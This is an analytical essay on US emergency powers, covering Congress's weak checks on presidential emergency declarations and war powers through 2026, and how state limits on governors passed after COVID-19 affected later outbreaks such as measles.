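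Congress neglected its role in this system almost from the start. It held no vote on ending an emergency until 2019, and the act sets no penalty for skipping the reviews it requires every six months. In September 2026 President Trump renewed the emergency declared after the September 11 attacks for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*). By then Congress should have reviewed it about fifty times.

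### The loss of the legislative veto

A deportation case weakened all three laws. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. Immigration law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such a decision. In 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people.

The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against the House in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress, which requires a bill that the president can veto. Wisconsin's highest court later adopted this reasoning in *Marklein*. A concurrent resolution also fails Burger's test because it never goes to the president.

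Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Chadha*, warned that the ruling doomed similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes. He saw the legislative veto as a fair bargain that let Congress delegate broad powers and still control them. Congress had made that kind of bargain in the National Emergencies Act, giving presidents an almost unlimited power to declare emergencies on the understanding that a simple majority could end them. After *Chadha*, presidents kept the power without that check.

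In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Ending an emergency against his wishes now takes two-thirds of both chambers. Justice Gorsuch called this "a one-way ratchet" during the November 2025 argument over Trump's tariffs, as Kranz notes. Pennsylvania's legislators faced the same problem after *Wolf v. Scarnati* and solved it by amending the state constitution. Congress has no comparable remedy, since a federal amendment needs two-thirds of both chambers and then three-quarters of the states.

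### The border wall, 2019

Congress had repeatedly refused to give Trump the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border. On 15 February 2019 he declared a national emergency there, which let him use a law on military construction that does not require Congress to approve each project. His administration planned to take $3.6 billion under that law. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) treats the declaration as a way around Congress.

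Congress first made real use of the National Emergencies Act's termination procedure in response to Trump's 2019 declaration of an emergency at the southern border. The House passed a joint resolution to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59–41, with twelve Republicans in favor. Trump vetoed it on 15 March. The House voted 248–181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress passed a second resolution that autumn, and he vetoed it on 15 October.

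Under the 1976 version of the act, the first vote would have ended the emergency within a month of its declaration. Instead, it lasted until President Biden revoked it on his first day in office, 20 January 2021. Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term.

### The energy emergency, 2025

Trump declared a national energy emergency on the same day, 20 January 2025, citing high prices and inadequate supply. His definition of energy covered oil, gas, coal, nuclear power and hydropower but left out wind, solar and battery storage, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage.

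The Interior Department used the declaration to speed up environmental reviews. Assessments that can take a year took about two weeks, and officials approved the reopening of a uranium mine in Utah 11 days after announcing that they would fast-track it.

In 2025, the Energy Department ordered old power plants to stay open. The J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May, but eight days earlier the department told its operator to keep it running for 90 days. It issued further orders in August and November. The first order had a net cost of $53 million. Between 2020 and 2024, the department issued eight such orders, all for extreme weather and none for more than four days. A plant owner, grid operator or transmission company asked for each of those, but nobody formally requested the 2025 orders.

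The department argued that demand from data centers would keep the grid under strain for years. Kranz, a lawyer at Harvard's environmental and energy law program, replies that a problem forecast for future years calls for a change in policy but isn't an emergency. She also points out that the Federal Power Act, the basis for the power plant orders, doesn't require a presidential declaration. Ending the energy emergency would therefore not have closed the Campbell plant.

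Opponents in Congress did worse than in 2019. In February 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution to end the energy emergency by 47–52, and Trump renewed the emergency with a published notice in January 2026. House leaders also avoided votes on the separate emergencies behind his tariffs. The act sets deadlines that force a vote, so in March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of that year's session would not count toward those deadlines.

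By October 2026 the Iran war had caused a real fuel shortage. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Vowed to Stop an "Energy Emergency"* reported that the emergency powers had kept some plants open and pushed through some oil projects but had not affected consumer prices.

### How many emergencies are in force

The exact number of emergencies in effect depends on whether one counts declarations that nobody has formally ended. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* counted 48 in early 2026. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list since 1979, showed at least 45 on 24 June, 44 of them renewed in the previous year. In August Trump declared another, over the security of the electricity grid, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

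Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for sanctions under IEEPA, and few people object to them individually. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to an analysis in The Spokesman-Review. Trump had already declared eight in his second term when WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* compared recent presidents. The number in effect has grown mainly because presidents of both parties renew their predecessors' declarations.

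Congress appears to have ended only one emergency itself. In April 2023 Biden signed a joint resolution terminating the COVID-19 emergency, a month before he had planned to end it.

### The Iran war votes, 2026

The War Powers Resolution has had its hardest test in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. As the law's 60-day limit approached, the administration argued that a ceasefire on 7 April had stopped the count. On 1 May, Trump wrote to congressional leaders that hostilities had "terminated", according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

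On 23 June the Senate voted 50–48 for a concurrent resolution, already passed by the House, directing President Trump to end hostilities. It was the first measure against the war that both chambers had passed. The White House said the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

Since *Chadha*, administrations of both parties have argued that such a resolution cannot bind a president. Supporters reply that *Chadha* concerned a power Congress had delegated, whereas the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so a president who fights without its consent has no authority for Congress to take back. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, said, "The president can't veto the Constitution." No court has settled the question for the Iran war, and one may never be able to. Scott Anderson of the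 Brookings Institution said in Geo News' *US Senate votes to halt Iran war in challenge to Trump* (2026) that it was unclear who would have standing to sue.

Fighting resumed on 7 July, and the administration notified Congress again. By September another 60 days had passed, which Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, gave as his reason for supporting a new resolution, according to CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*. The resolution failed 49–50, and the war continued.

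The latest vote was on 19 November, after midterm elections in which Republicans lost heavily, partly because of the war. *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected another House-passed resolution 48–51, in the 21st war powers vote since the war began. Tillis voted no this time. He told CBS News (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*) that without the president's involvement the measure was "just a statement from Congress", and that he had already made that statement. *Chadha* has probably also weakened the procedure by giving senators little reason to defy a president of their own party over a vote that he will ignore.

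Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 Senate seats and a projected 258 in the House, according to Outlook India's *Senate Blocks Iran War Powers Resolution 51-48*. That is well short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a veto if every member votes. Kaine said his party was considering using government funding bills instead, Murray reports in *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*. Funding gives Congress more leverage because it can withhold money by doing nothing, although a president may respond by refusing to sign the rest of the budget.

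### Which limits bind

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency expires when a president forgets to renew it or doesn't care whether it continues. The Brennan Center's list includes an emergency over Russian uranium that expired in 2013 and one over Iran that lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal notice came late. But a president who wants to keep an emergency can renew it alone by publishing a notice. In Montana and Kentucky, by contrast, a governor needs legislators' votes to continue an emergency, so it ends if they do nothing.

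The 60-day clock for wars has a different weakness, the lack of a court ruling like the one that made Wisconsin's 60-day limit on emergencies effective. On paper the two limits are equally strict, and the war clock does not depend on a presidential notice. In *Fabick*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that Governor Evers could not restart the state's limit by declaring the same emergency again. No court has ruled on whether the Trump administration acted lawfully in 2026 when it stopped the war powers clock and later began a new one.

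Federal courts have been more willing to rule on how a president uses emergency powers than on whether an emergency exists. Goitein told The Nation (2026) that in four cases involving Trump's declared emergencies, the Supreme Court had found that the statutes did not give him the powers he claimed, but had not questioned the declarations. After the Court's tariff ruling in February 2026, Trump ended the tariffs it had found unlawful, but a month later he renewed the trade deficit emergency he had used to justify them.

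This check works best when someone who has lost money can sue, as the importers could. It does little when an emergency declaration mainly moves public funds or speeds up permits, because fewer people can show a direct injury and a court may take years to reach the question.

### Why reform has stalled

Reformers mostly agree that emergencies should end unless Congress approves them. The *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced in June 2025, would end a declaration after 20 days of congressional session unless both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed it. Each yearly renewal would need the same approval. A president who failed to win approval could not declare another emergency over substantially the same circumstances for the rest of his term. He also could not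 use emergency powers to pay for anything Congress had refused to fund, a rule that would have blocked the 2019 plan for the border wall.

The bill would make the veto irrelevant, since a president seeking approval for an emergency has no reason to veto the resolution that grants it. The president could still act at once, and 20 session days often span a month or more, which leaves plenty of time to respond to a sudden crisis. One objection is that Congress would have to vote on more than 40 sanctions emergencies every year and might let a useful one lapse by accident. The bill lets Congress approve several emergencies in a single resolution, which reduces that risk but could turn the yearly vote into a formality.

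Earlier attempts came from both parties. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, introduced the ARTICLE ONE Act in 2019 with a 30-day limit, and a Senate committee approved it. House Democrats put similar rules in the Protecting Our Democracy Act, which the House passed in 2021 and the Senate never took up. Cohen's bill went to four House committees and has not reached a vote.

A president can veto these bills, just as he can veto the resolutions they are meant to replace. The 1970s were unusual because Congress overrode Nixon's veto when Watergate had weakened him, and Presidents Ford and Carter signed the other two acts. Members of a president's own party also have little wish to limit him, and both parties have held the office often enough to value its emergency powers. Democrats condemned the 2019 border emergency, but in 2022 Biden relied on the COVID-19 emergency for his student loan plan.

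Support for reform is broader outside Congress. The ACLU and the Brennan Center joined two groups on the right, Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, in a letter calling for reform, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. They sent it in October 2024, weeks before a close election, when neither side knew which party's president would hold the powers next.

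## Which states curtailed emergency powers, and why

Reform of presidential emergency powers stalled, but many state legislatures limited their governors' emergency powers, while others left the law unchanged. The simplest explanation is that the governors who imposed the strictest measures provoked the strongest reaction.

Florida and New Jersey don't fit that explanation. *Executive-Legislative Policymaking Under Crisis* (Birkhead, Harden and Windett, 2023) reports that Florida's stay-at-home order lasted 45 days and the state never required masks in public. New Jersey's stay-at-home order lasted 80 days and its mask mandate 415. Yet in 2021 Florida's legislators limited their governor's power to declare emergencies, while in New Jersey none of the 12 bills against the governor's powers or pandemic policies reached a floor vote. But Moran-McCabe and Baumle list New Jersey among the 21 states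 with new limits, so the comparison depends partly on which count one uses.

### Party control

The pattern is clearer across all 50 states. The table groups them by party control, using the classification in *Exploring Intra-State Tensions in Government Responses to COVID-19* (Federman and Curley, 2022), and shows how many in each group are on Moran-McCabe and Baumle's list.

| Party control | States | States with new limits |
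|---|---|---|
| Republican governor and legislature | 23 | 15 |
| Democratic governor, Republican legislature | 7 | 3 |
| Republican governor, Democratic legislature | 3 | 0 |
| Democratic governor and legislature | 15 | 2 |
| Split legislature (Alaska and Minnesota) | 2 | 1 |

Republican legislatures passed limits on emergency powers in 18 of the 30 states they controlled, and Democratic legislatures did so in two of 18. The list of states with limits leaves out Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, whose Democratic governors also lost powers. Adding them would raise the count for states with a Republican legislature and a Democratic governor to six of seven.

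Xue Zhang, Mildred Warner and Gen Meredith tested this pattern statistically in *Factors limiting US public health emergency authority during COVID-19* (2023). They looked at which of the 50 states passed limits in 2021 and 2022, and whether five characteristics of a state's government predicted them:

- its policy response to COVID-19
- Republican control
- the professionalism of its legislature, meaning roughly how close it comes to a full-time body with good pay and a large staff
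- the autonomy of its local governments
- its habit of overriding local governments on other subjects.

Their data on the laws came from the Temple center. According to *COVID-19 Mortality Rates were Higher in States that Limited Governments* (Zhang, Warner and Meredith, 2023), a brief about the study, the researchers also used the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, which scores the strictness of government measures such as school closures. They compared the averages of states with and without limits, then fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once.

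States where Republicans controlled the whole government were more likely to limit the emergency powers of governors, state health officials and local health officials. Limits were less common in states with more professional legislatures. The three researchers concluded that the limits came mainly from politicization and competition between governors and legislatures, and much less from a reaction against the COVID-19 measures.

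Their finding about Republican control is more convincing than their explanation, which is competition between the branches. That explanation fits Kentucky, where the parties fought over Beshear's orders for a year. But 17 of the 21 states on the Temple list had a governor of the same party as the legislators who passed the limits. Some of these governors, such as DeSantis in Florida, willingly signed restrictions that mostly bound other people. Others, such as DeWine in Ohio and Holcomb in Indiana, vetoed the bills, and legislators overrode the vetoes.

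Federman and Curley, who compared ten states, better explain the fights within one party. They found that efforts to limit executive power succeeded mainly where the two branches were divided, either by party, as in Michigan and Pennsylvania, or by ideology, as in Ohio, where a conservative legislature faced a more moderate Republican governor. Hawaii and Nevada, which Democrats controlled, had little conflict. Federman and Curley acknowledge that ten cases can't establish a rule, and they picked Florida and Michigan because conflict there had drawn heavy press coverage.

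### Strictness

Birkhead and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether strict orders provoked legislators. They gave each governor a strictness score for 2020 based on 15 measures, such as how long masks were mandatory and how long restaurants stayed closed. They also collected bills introduced from 2020 to 2022 that would change pandemic policy, oversee the governor or limit emergency powers. At least one such bill passed in 24 states. Legislatures passed a law specifically limiting the governor's emergency powers in only about 15 of the 150 combinations of state and year.

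For Democratic governors, the strictness of their orders made almost no difference. A governor whose orders were one standard deviation stricter than average, or stricter than those of roughly five in six governors, was about one percentage point less likely to see legislators pass a law curtailing emergency powers. The margin of error was at least 13 points either way. Which party controlled the legislature mattered far more. A Democratic governor with average orders was about 40 points more likely to face such a law if Republicans controlled the legislature, though the data are also consistent with a gap as small as five points.

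Strictness may have mattered for Republican governors, however. Where Republicans also controlled the legislature, a governor whose orders were one standard deviation stricter was about 12 percentage points more likely to face a law against his emergency powers, an estimate that just misses statistical significance. Birkhead and colleagues count this against their own theory, which predicted less trouble for stricter Republican governors. But the simple explanation predicts it, and it fits Ohio, where DeWine's orders were stricter than his legislature wanted.

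Their data also show that legislatures rolled policy back further where the governor had been stricter. Much of that result comes from the method, so it supports that explanation less strongly than it appears to. When a legislature passed a broad limit, as Florida's did, the researchers recorded the governor's restrictions as dropping to zero, which is a larger drop for a strict governor than for a lenient one.

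A more promising explanation is that legislators reacted to how far the governor's orders were from what they would accept. Birkhead and colleagues estimated, for each state, the range of policies that opponents lacked the votes to change, given the rules on vetoes and ending debate. Democratic governors whose orders fell within that range were about 30 percentage points less likely to face a law limiting their emergency powers. John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, a Democrat with a Republican legislature, stayed within that range and kept his policies.

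But the estimates of what legislators wanted are rough, because they come from general ideology scores. They imply that Governor Laura Kelly of Kansas issued milder orders than the typical member of her Republican senate preferred, which is hard to believe. She still lost emergency powers, as did Idaho's Republican governor, Brad Little, whose orders were close to the middle of the estimated range. Moran-McCabe and Baumle also list Louisiana among the states that passed limits, so Edwards may not have kept his powers as fully as he appears to have.

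Birkhead and colleagues think their theory failed because most legislatures responded a year after governors issued their orders in the spring of 2020. By then vaccines had arrived, public opinion had polarized and an election had taken place, so legislators may have been responding more to the politics of the time than to the orders.

### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Strictness is hard to separate from party. *Associations between governor political affiliation and COVID-19 cases and deaths* cites studies showing that Republican governors were slower to issue stay-at-home orders, that Democratic governors kept theirs longer, and that a governor's party was the best predictor of a mask mandate. In Birkhead and colleagues' data, the governor's party, the legislature's ideology and a few other characteristics account for about 80 percent of the variation in strictness, leaving only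 a fifth in which strictness could show an effect of its own. Their 150 observations also include only 50 strictness scores, one for each state.

Governors may also have issued milder orders to keep legislatures from curtailing their powers. Those facing a legislature one standard deviation more conservative issued orders that were 40 to 50 percent of a standard deviation milder, even after accounting for the governor's party. Birkhead and colleagues think these governors anticipated how legislators would react. If they are right, the governors most at risk of losing their powers held back, and the weak link between strictness and curtailment understates how much curtailment stricter orders would have provoked. But governors and legislators in conservative states may simply answer to the same conservative voters.

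Better evidence would have to come from places where the strictness of restrictions varied for reasons unrelated to party, which a comparison of fifty states in a single pandemic can't provide. Some states closed businesses county by county when infections passed a threshold. Researchers could compare how legislators of the same party from counties just above and just below the threshold voted on emergency powers. Evidence from countries where conservative governments imposed strict lockdowns would also help, as would evidence from an emergency that the two American parties did not dispute.

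Researchers have not tested whether model bills contributed to the new limits. A conservative network such as the American Legislative Exchange Council would mostly reach Republican legislators, so party control could predict new limits even if many of those legislators had no strong complaint about their own governor.

### COVID-19 deaths

The three researchers also found higher COVID-19 death rates in states that limited emergency authority. The study reports only an association, but Zhang and colleagues overstate it in their brief by writing about "the effects of those limits".

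Most of the laws passed in the spring and early summer of 2021, so they can't have caused deaths in the previous winter's wave, one of the worst of the pandemic. Later deaths depended heavily on vaccination, and people in Republican-leaning states were less likely to be vaccinated. Voters who elect legislators opposed to mandates are also, on average, less willing to wear masks and get vaccinated, so those states might have had more deaths even without the laws. The structural equation model does not solve this problem, because the researchers decide in advance which variables can influence which. Party control is also a rough measure of how people behaved.

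Another problem is that a limit can cause deaths only if it stops an order that an official would otherwise have issued. By the summer of 2021, many Republican governors had no intention of closing businesses or requiring masks again. An effect is most likely to appear where someone still wanted to act, such as in Kentucky when legislators ended its school mask requirement in September 2021. Researchers could learn much more by tracking deaths in such places before and after the law, and comparing them with similar places that had no new law, than by comparing state averages.

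The association would be expected whether or not the laws caused deaths, so none of this shows that they were harmless.

### Whether legislators were restoring ordinary checks

Many supporters of the limits deny that partisanship had much to do with them. Pacific Legal Foundation's *New York Times confuses legislative check on unilateral power with partisan warfare* argues that a legislature restricting the executive is a classic example of checks and balances, and that chronic problems call for legislative input even if the first days of a crisis require speed. The foundation litigates against government regulation, so it has a stake in the argument. RealClearPolicy's *States Respond to Governors' COVID-Era Emergency Powers* (2021) quotes an Ohio state senator who said many of his colleagues would have scoffed in early 2020 at the idea that a governor could use so much unilateral power.

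The old statutes gave legislators a real grievance. Weiss (2021), in *Binding the Bound*, surveyed the emergency laws of all 50 states and found that they left the substance of emergency rules to the governor. The legislature could do little more than end the emergency altogether. Legislators who wanted to keep the emergency declaration but reopen restaurants had no easy way to do so. Weiss suggests that this concentration of power helps explain the resistance to COVID-19 rules. It might also explain why some legislatures changed their laws and others didn't, but neither statistical study includes the old statute's design as a variable.

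If legislators were trying to restore checks regardless of party, we would expect them to have limited governors of their own party too. Republicans did so in the 15 states in the first row of the table. Ballotpedia's *Eight states have enacted laws limiting governors' emergency powers* found early in 2021 that five of the first eight states to act were under one-party control, including Colorado and New York, which Democrats controlled. New York's law was a substantial check, but Colorado's mainly required the governor's administration to report to the legislature on its emergency spending.

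After those early cases, very few Democratic legislatures curtailed emergency powers. Legislative leaders also tended to protect governors of their own party. Birkhead and colleagues found that the share of pandemic bills that got a floor vote was about 18 points higher under divided government, and 30 points higher counting only years when legislators introduced such bills. Legislators with a consistent view of the separation of powers would have brought these bills to a vote just as often when their own party held the governor's office.

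Many of the laws are also hard to describe as restoring a check on the governor. A time limit or a ratification requirement gives legislators a say in what the governor does, whereas a ban on mask mandates stops anyone from imposing one. Bloomberg Law's *Pandemic Backlash Leaves Cities With Less Decision-Making Power* (2021) reported that sponsors of limits on cities and counties did not want local leaders to be able to impose mandates or closures in future. By then many communities had already lifted their restrictions. This is the best evidence that dislike of particular measures shaped the laws, even if the strictness of a state's own governor predicted little.

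Public health lawyers are more critical. Stanford Law School's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* reports a study by Michelle Mello and colleagues of 65 laws with effects beyond the COVID-19 pandemic. They concluded that the laws made the weaknesses of the old system worse, and that political forces had pushed reform "strongly in one direction". Schwab calls the response a "shortsighted" overcorrection. Both judgments come from people who value strong emergency powers, but the direction of the laws is documented. Few legislatures paired new limits with clearer powers for the next outbreak, as they might have done if they had only wanted a better balance.

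The appeal to checks and balances explains the time limits in Ohio and Kentucky fairly well, but not why so few Democratic legislatures wanted such limits, even though Democratic governors had on average issued stricter orders.

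## What the new limits did in later outbreaks

Measles has been the biggest test of the new state laws since COVID-19. CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026) reports 2,289 cases in 2025 and 6,943 in 2026 up to 3 December, the most in any year since 1991. In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization decided that the United States could no longer claim to have eliminated the disease.

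A person with measles is contagious from four days before the rash appears, and the virus can stay in the air for up to two hours after that person leaves. The rash can take up to 21 days to develop after exposure. Officials therefore vaccinate, isolate the sick, and keep exposed people without immunity at home or out of school for about three weeks. Mask mandates and business closures, which caused most of the anger in 2020, matter much less for controlling measles. A law against them may not affect a measles response, but even a short clause restricting quarantine could hamper it badly.

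### Ohio

The clearest known case of a new law stopping a health official from acting is from Columbus. After SB 22 took effect in June 2021, COVID-19 cases rose again, and the city's health commissioner, Mysheika Roberts, advised people to wear masks. She said she could not require masks because SB 22 barred "a blanket order to the whole population", according to News 5 Cleveland. The evidence is her own account, and it concerns the pandemic legislators were reacting to, not a later outbreak.

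In November 2022, two unvaccinated two-year-olds were in a central Ohio hospital with rash and fever from what proved to be measles. Neither had known contact with a measles patient, and *Notes from the Field* (Tiller, Masters and colleagues, 2023) reports that doctors were treating both for other illnesses before they considered measles. SB 22 limited quarantine to people in "direct contact" with a diagnosed patient (Ohio Revised Code, *Section 3701.13 Department of health*, 2021). The law therefore ruled out quarantining the children's contacts before the diagnosis, but nobody yet had a reason to quarantine them.

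SB 22 left in place the ordinary tools for use after a diagnosis. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *The balance of power* explains that health departments kept the power to quarantine individual people, which school districts do not have. The phrase "direct contact" could still cause problems with an airborne disease. A child who entered a clinic's waiting room an hour after a measles patient had left might well be infected without meeting the patient. There is no sign that anyone in Columbus challenged a quarantine on this ground.

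The review article *Contagion comeback* counts 86 cases in the central Ohio outbreak, which ended in 2023. This makes Ohio the best example of a state that contained an outbreak under a severe new law. It does not show that local officials were wrong to fear the law. Donna Skoda, the health commissioner of Summit County, worried in 2021 that SB 22 would help tuberculosis spread, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Summit Public Health Commissioner Concerned About Bill that Limits Health Department Orders* (2021). Tuberculosis can take years to cause symptoms, so a few years without a rise in cases would prove little. But her warning was a prediction, not evidence that the law did harm.

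### Texas, South Carolina, Utah and Arizona

The next large outbreaks were much bigger. West Texas had 762 cases in 2025, and two children died before the outbreak ended that August, according to KPBS's *Surging measles cases nationwide prompt county officials to urge vaccinations* (2026). South Carolina's ended in 2026 after 997 cases. An outbreak in Utah and Arizona that began in August 2025 had passed 950 cases by June 2026.

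None of these states declared an emergency over measles, so caps on the length of a declaration did not apply. New York's declaration of October 2026 was the first by any state since cases began to rise in 2025, according to *New York declares state disaster emergency over rising measles cases*, an ABC News story carried by The Pulse of NH. Some governors may have held back because of the new limits, but there is no direct evidence of this.

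Texas is among the states that took away authority to impose mask mandates, according to Michigan Public's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026), an NPR story. That probably made little difference in West Texas, since masks are a minor tool against measles. It is unclear whether any law interfered with quarantine in Texas, South Carolina or Arizona. The case totals can't show this, because an outbreak can grow large in an unvaccinated community regardless of the law.

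Utah is the most plausible case of a limit doing harm in a measles outbreak. It had restricted health officials' emergency orders in more ways than any other state, and Michigan Public reports that Utah and Kansas weakened quarantine and isolation. By March 2026 measles had reached every health district in Utah, and officials had stopped trying to contain it by tracing every contact. They had moved to "mitigation", which means reducing the harm from a virus that is already spreading widely.

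The state epidemiologist, Leisha Nolen, said the change came when the outbreak reached "a point where you no longer have control over it", and she did not blame the law. HealthDay's *Anguished Parents. Doctors In Tears. Utah's Long Measles Outbreak Takes A Toll* (2026), a KFF Health News story, attributes the loss of control to falling vaccination rates and health departments' "shoestring budgets". To show that the law contributed, someone would have to find exposed people whom officials wanted to quarantine but legally couldn't.

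### Pennsylvania and New York

Pennsylvania's outbreak, the deadliest of 2026, began in April. By mid-November the state had reported seven measles-associated deaths, according to *US loses measles elimination status after nearly three decades* (2026). A death counts as measles-associated if there was evidence of measles, even if measles was not the main cause. The Lancaster County coroner disputed that measles had contributed to one infant's death. Cases rose from 393 on 25 August to more than 1,000 in early October.

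Pennsylvania relied mostly on vaccination. By late August, health staff had given more than 4,100 doses at 91 pop-up clinics (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2026). In September, providers across the state gave more than 53,000 doses, more than double the usual monthly number (Pennsylvania Department of Health, 2026). Quarantine also remained available. Allegheny County's health director warned schools that pupils could have to stay home for 21 days (Morrison, 2026).

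The 2021 constitutional amendments concern disaster declarations, so they did not affect these tools. If Governor Josh Shapiro had declared an emergency, it would have ended after 21 days unless both chambers extended it. He had not declared one by early October, perhaps because he did not need to, but no public explanation has come to light.

New York's order shows what Shapiro could have gained. Governor Kathy Hochul declared a disaster emergency on 5 October 2026, when the state had 108 measles cases, 92 of them since mid-July in 18 rural counties with low vaccination. Her order let pharmacists vaccinate children as young as two, paramedics and midwives give the vaccine, and registered nurses order tests. It also required providers to report every measles vaccination within 72 hours, but it closed nothing. New York's legislature gave itself the power in 2021 to cancel a declaration by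 a vote of both chambers, but Hochul, unlike Shapiro, could count on a friendly legislature.

### Mpox and bird flu

Mpox, a viral disease that spreads mainly through close skin contact, infected about 30,000 people in the United States in 2022. Officials responded by testing people, advising patients to isolate, and offering a vaccine that was scarce for the first months. State limits on closures and on mask and vaccine mandates had little effect on these measures. Some states had also narrowed their isolation and quarantine powers, but it is not known whether this kept any health officer from isolating an mpox patient.

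H5N1 bird flu was detected in American dairy cattle in March 2024. The following month the US Department of Agriculture ordered farmers to test milking cows before moving them across state lines. By early 2025 about 70 people had caught the virus, most of them farm workers. The state laws passed after COVID-19 probably did not affect the testing order, because it was federal and concerned livestock. They could have affected quarantine of exposed workers, but it is not established whether they did.

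### Pennsylvania's opioid emergency

The clearest example of a limit restricting a governor involves opioid overdoses rather than an infectious disease. Governor Tom Wolf declared an emergency over them in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days. According to WHYY's *Wolf wants to extend opioid emergency declaration; GOP skeptical*, the declaration loosened regulations so people could get into drug treatment faster and let agencies share resources more freely.

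After Pennsylvania's 2021 amendments, Wolf could issue only one more opioid disaster declaration on his own, for 21 days. He signed it in early August and asked the General Assembly to cut short its summer recess to extend it. The senate was due back on 20 September and the house on 27 September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pennsylvania’s 15th opioid disaster declaration to be the last, lawmakers say*. The declaration expired on 25 August, before either chamber was due back. Wolf would have renewed it under the old rules, so the new limit changed the outcome.

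It is much less clear whether the lapse led to more deaths. Legislative leaders said ordinary laws were the better tool and pointed to more than a dozen they had passed since 2016. Wolf said the work would remain a priority "with or without a disaster declaration", TribLive reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that annual overdose deaths were about 4,500 in the first two years of the declaration but passed 5,000 again in 2020, while it was still in force. Wolf attributed the increase to the pandemic's isolation and disruption. Because other factors can change the yearly totals this much, the totals can't show what effect the lapse had.

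The legislators had a good argument in this case. After three and a half years, the emergency was no longer a response to something sudden, and they had had plenty of time to put useful waivers into permanent law. But the arrangement was weak for a sudden emergency that began during the summer recess, because the declaration would expire before members were due back.

### Where a limit bound

| Outbreak or emergency | Main tool | Legal limit | Did it bind? |
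|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, Columbus, 2021 | Citywide mask order | SB 22 bars blanket orders by health departments | Yes, by the health commissioner's account |
| Measles, central Ohio, 2022–23 (86 cases) | Quarantine of contacts | SB 22 allows it only for direct contacts of diagnosed patients | No sign that it did |
| Measles, West Texas, 2025 (762) | Vaccination | Limits on mask mandates | Unlikely for masks; unknown for quarantine |
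| Measles, South Carolina, 2025–26 (997) | Vaccination and quarantine | Not established | Unknown |
| Measles, Utah and Arizona, from 2025 (over 950 by June 2026) | Isolation and quarantine, then mitigation | Utah's limits on orders and quarantine; Arizona's not established | Unknown; Utah's officials cite the outbreak's scale |
| Measles, Pennsylvania, 2026 (over 1,000 by October) | Vaccination clinics, quarantine | 21-day limit on declarations | Not directly, as the governor had declared no emergency by early October |
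| Measles, New York, 2026 (108 by October) | Declaration that loosened medical rules | Legislature can end a declaration | No |
| Mpox, 2022 (about 30,000 nationally) | Vaccination, advice to isolate | Varies by state | Unknown |
| H5N1, from 2024 (about 70 people by early 2025) | Testing of cattle | State limits mostly concern people and businesses | Probably not for testing; unknown for quarantine |
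| Opioid overdoses, Pennsylvania, 2021 | Declaration that loosened treatment rules | 21-day limit on declarations | Yes, though any effect on deaths is unknown |

The two cases marked "yes" are a mask order and a set of waivers, both from 2021. They are weak evidence for the more alarming predictions, but there may be other cases we don't know about. The public rarely hears when a health officer drops an idea for an order after asking a lawyer whether it is legal.

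### Other reasons for a weak response

Officials may lack staff, money or the willingness to act, as well as legal authority. HealthDay's *In Vaccine-Skeptical California County, A Potential Playbook To Contain Measles* (2026) describes an outbreak in Shasta County, in rural northern California. After the first case in January 2026, more than a dozen nurses, epidemiologists and other staff met, then contacted more than 600 people who might have been exposed. The outbreak stopped at nine cases. Utah had 673 cases by late May. At the same number of contacts per case, its health departments would have had to reach about 45,000 people, though the real number would be lower because patients share contacts. Changing a quarantine statute would not have supplied the staff for that work.

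Money can run short for reasons unrelated to any backlash law. PhillyVoice's *Gov. Shapiro blasts RFK Jr* (2026) reports that Governor Shapiro said in September 2026 that Pennsylvania would accept no more federal measles funding until Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, acknowledged the state's deaths. His decision, made in a political dispute, left the state with less money than it could have had.

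Willingness to issue orders is harder to measure. Shapiro had defended Wolf's pandemic orders in court as attorney general, but when he ran for governor in 2022 he opposed mask and vaccine mandates and said officials should "educate, empower, and respect people's personal decisions". His measles campaign followed that approach, with clinics and persuasion. But he might not have ordered more even if COVID-19 had never happened, since vaccination is the best tool against measles anyway.

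The memory of COVID-19 made it harder to strengthen the rules during the outbreak. Pennsylvania's health department had been drafting new disease regulations since 2024 that would raise the number of reportable diseases and conditions from 63 to 116 and widen its authority to control outbreaks. The department's case for wider authority stems from a state supreme court ruling that its existing regulations did not let it require masks in schools, according to WPSU's *Pennsylvania weighs granting its health department broader authority over disease control* (2026). The court noted that the department could change those regulations.

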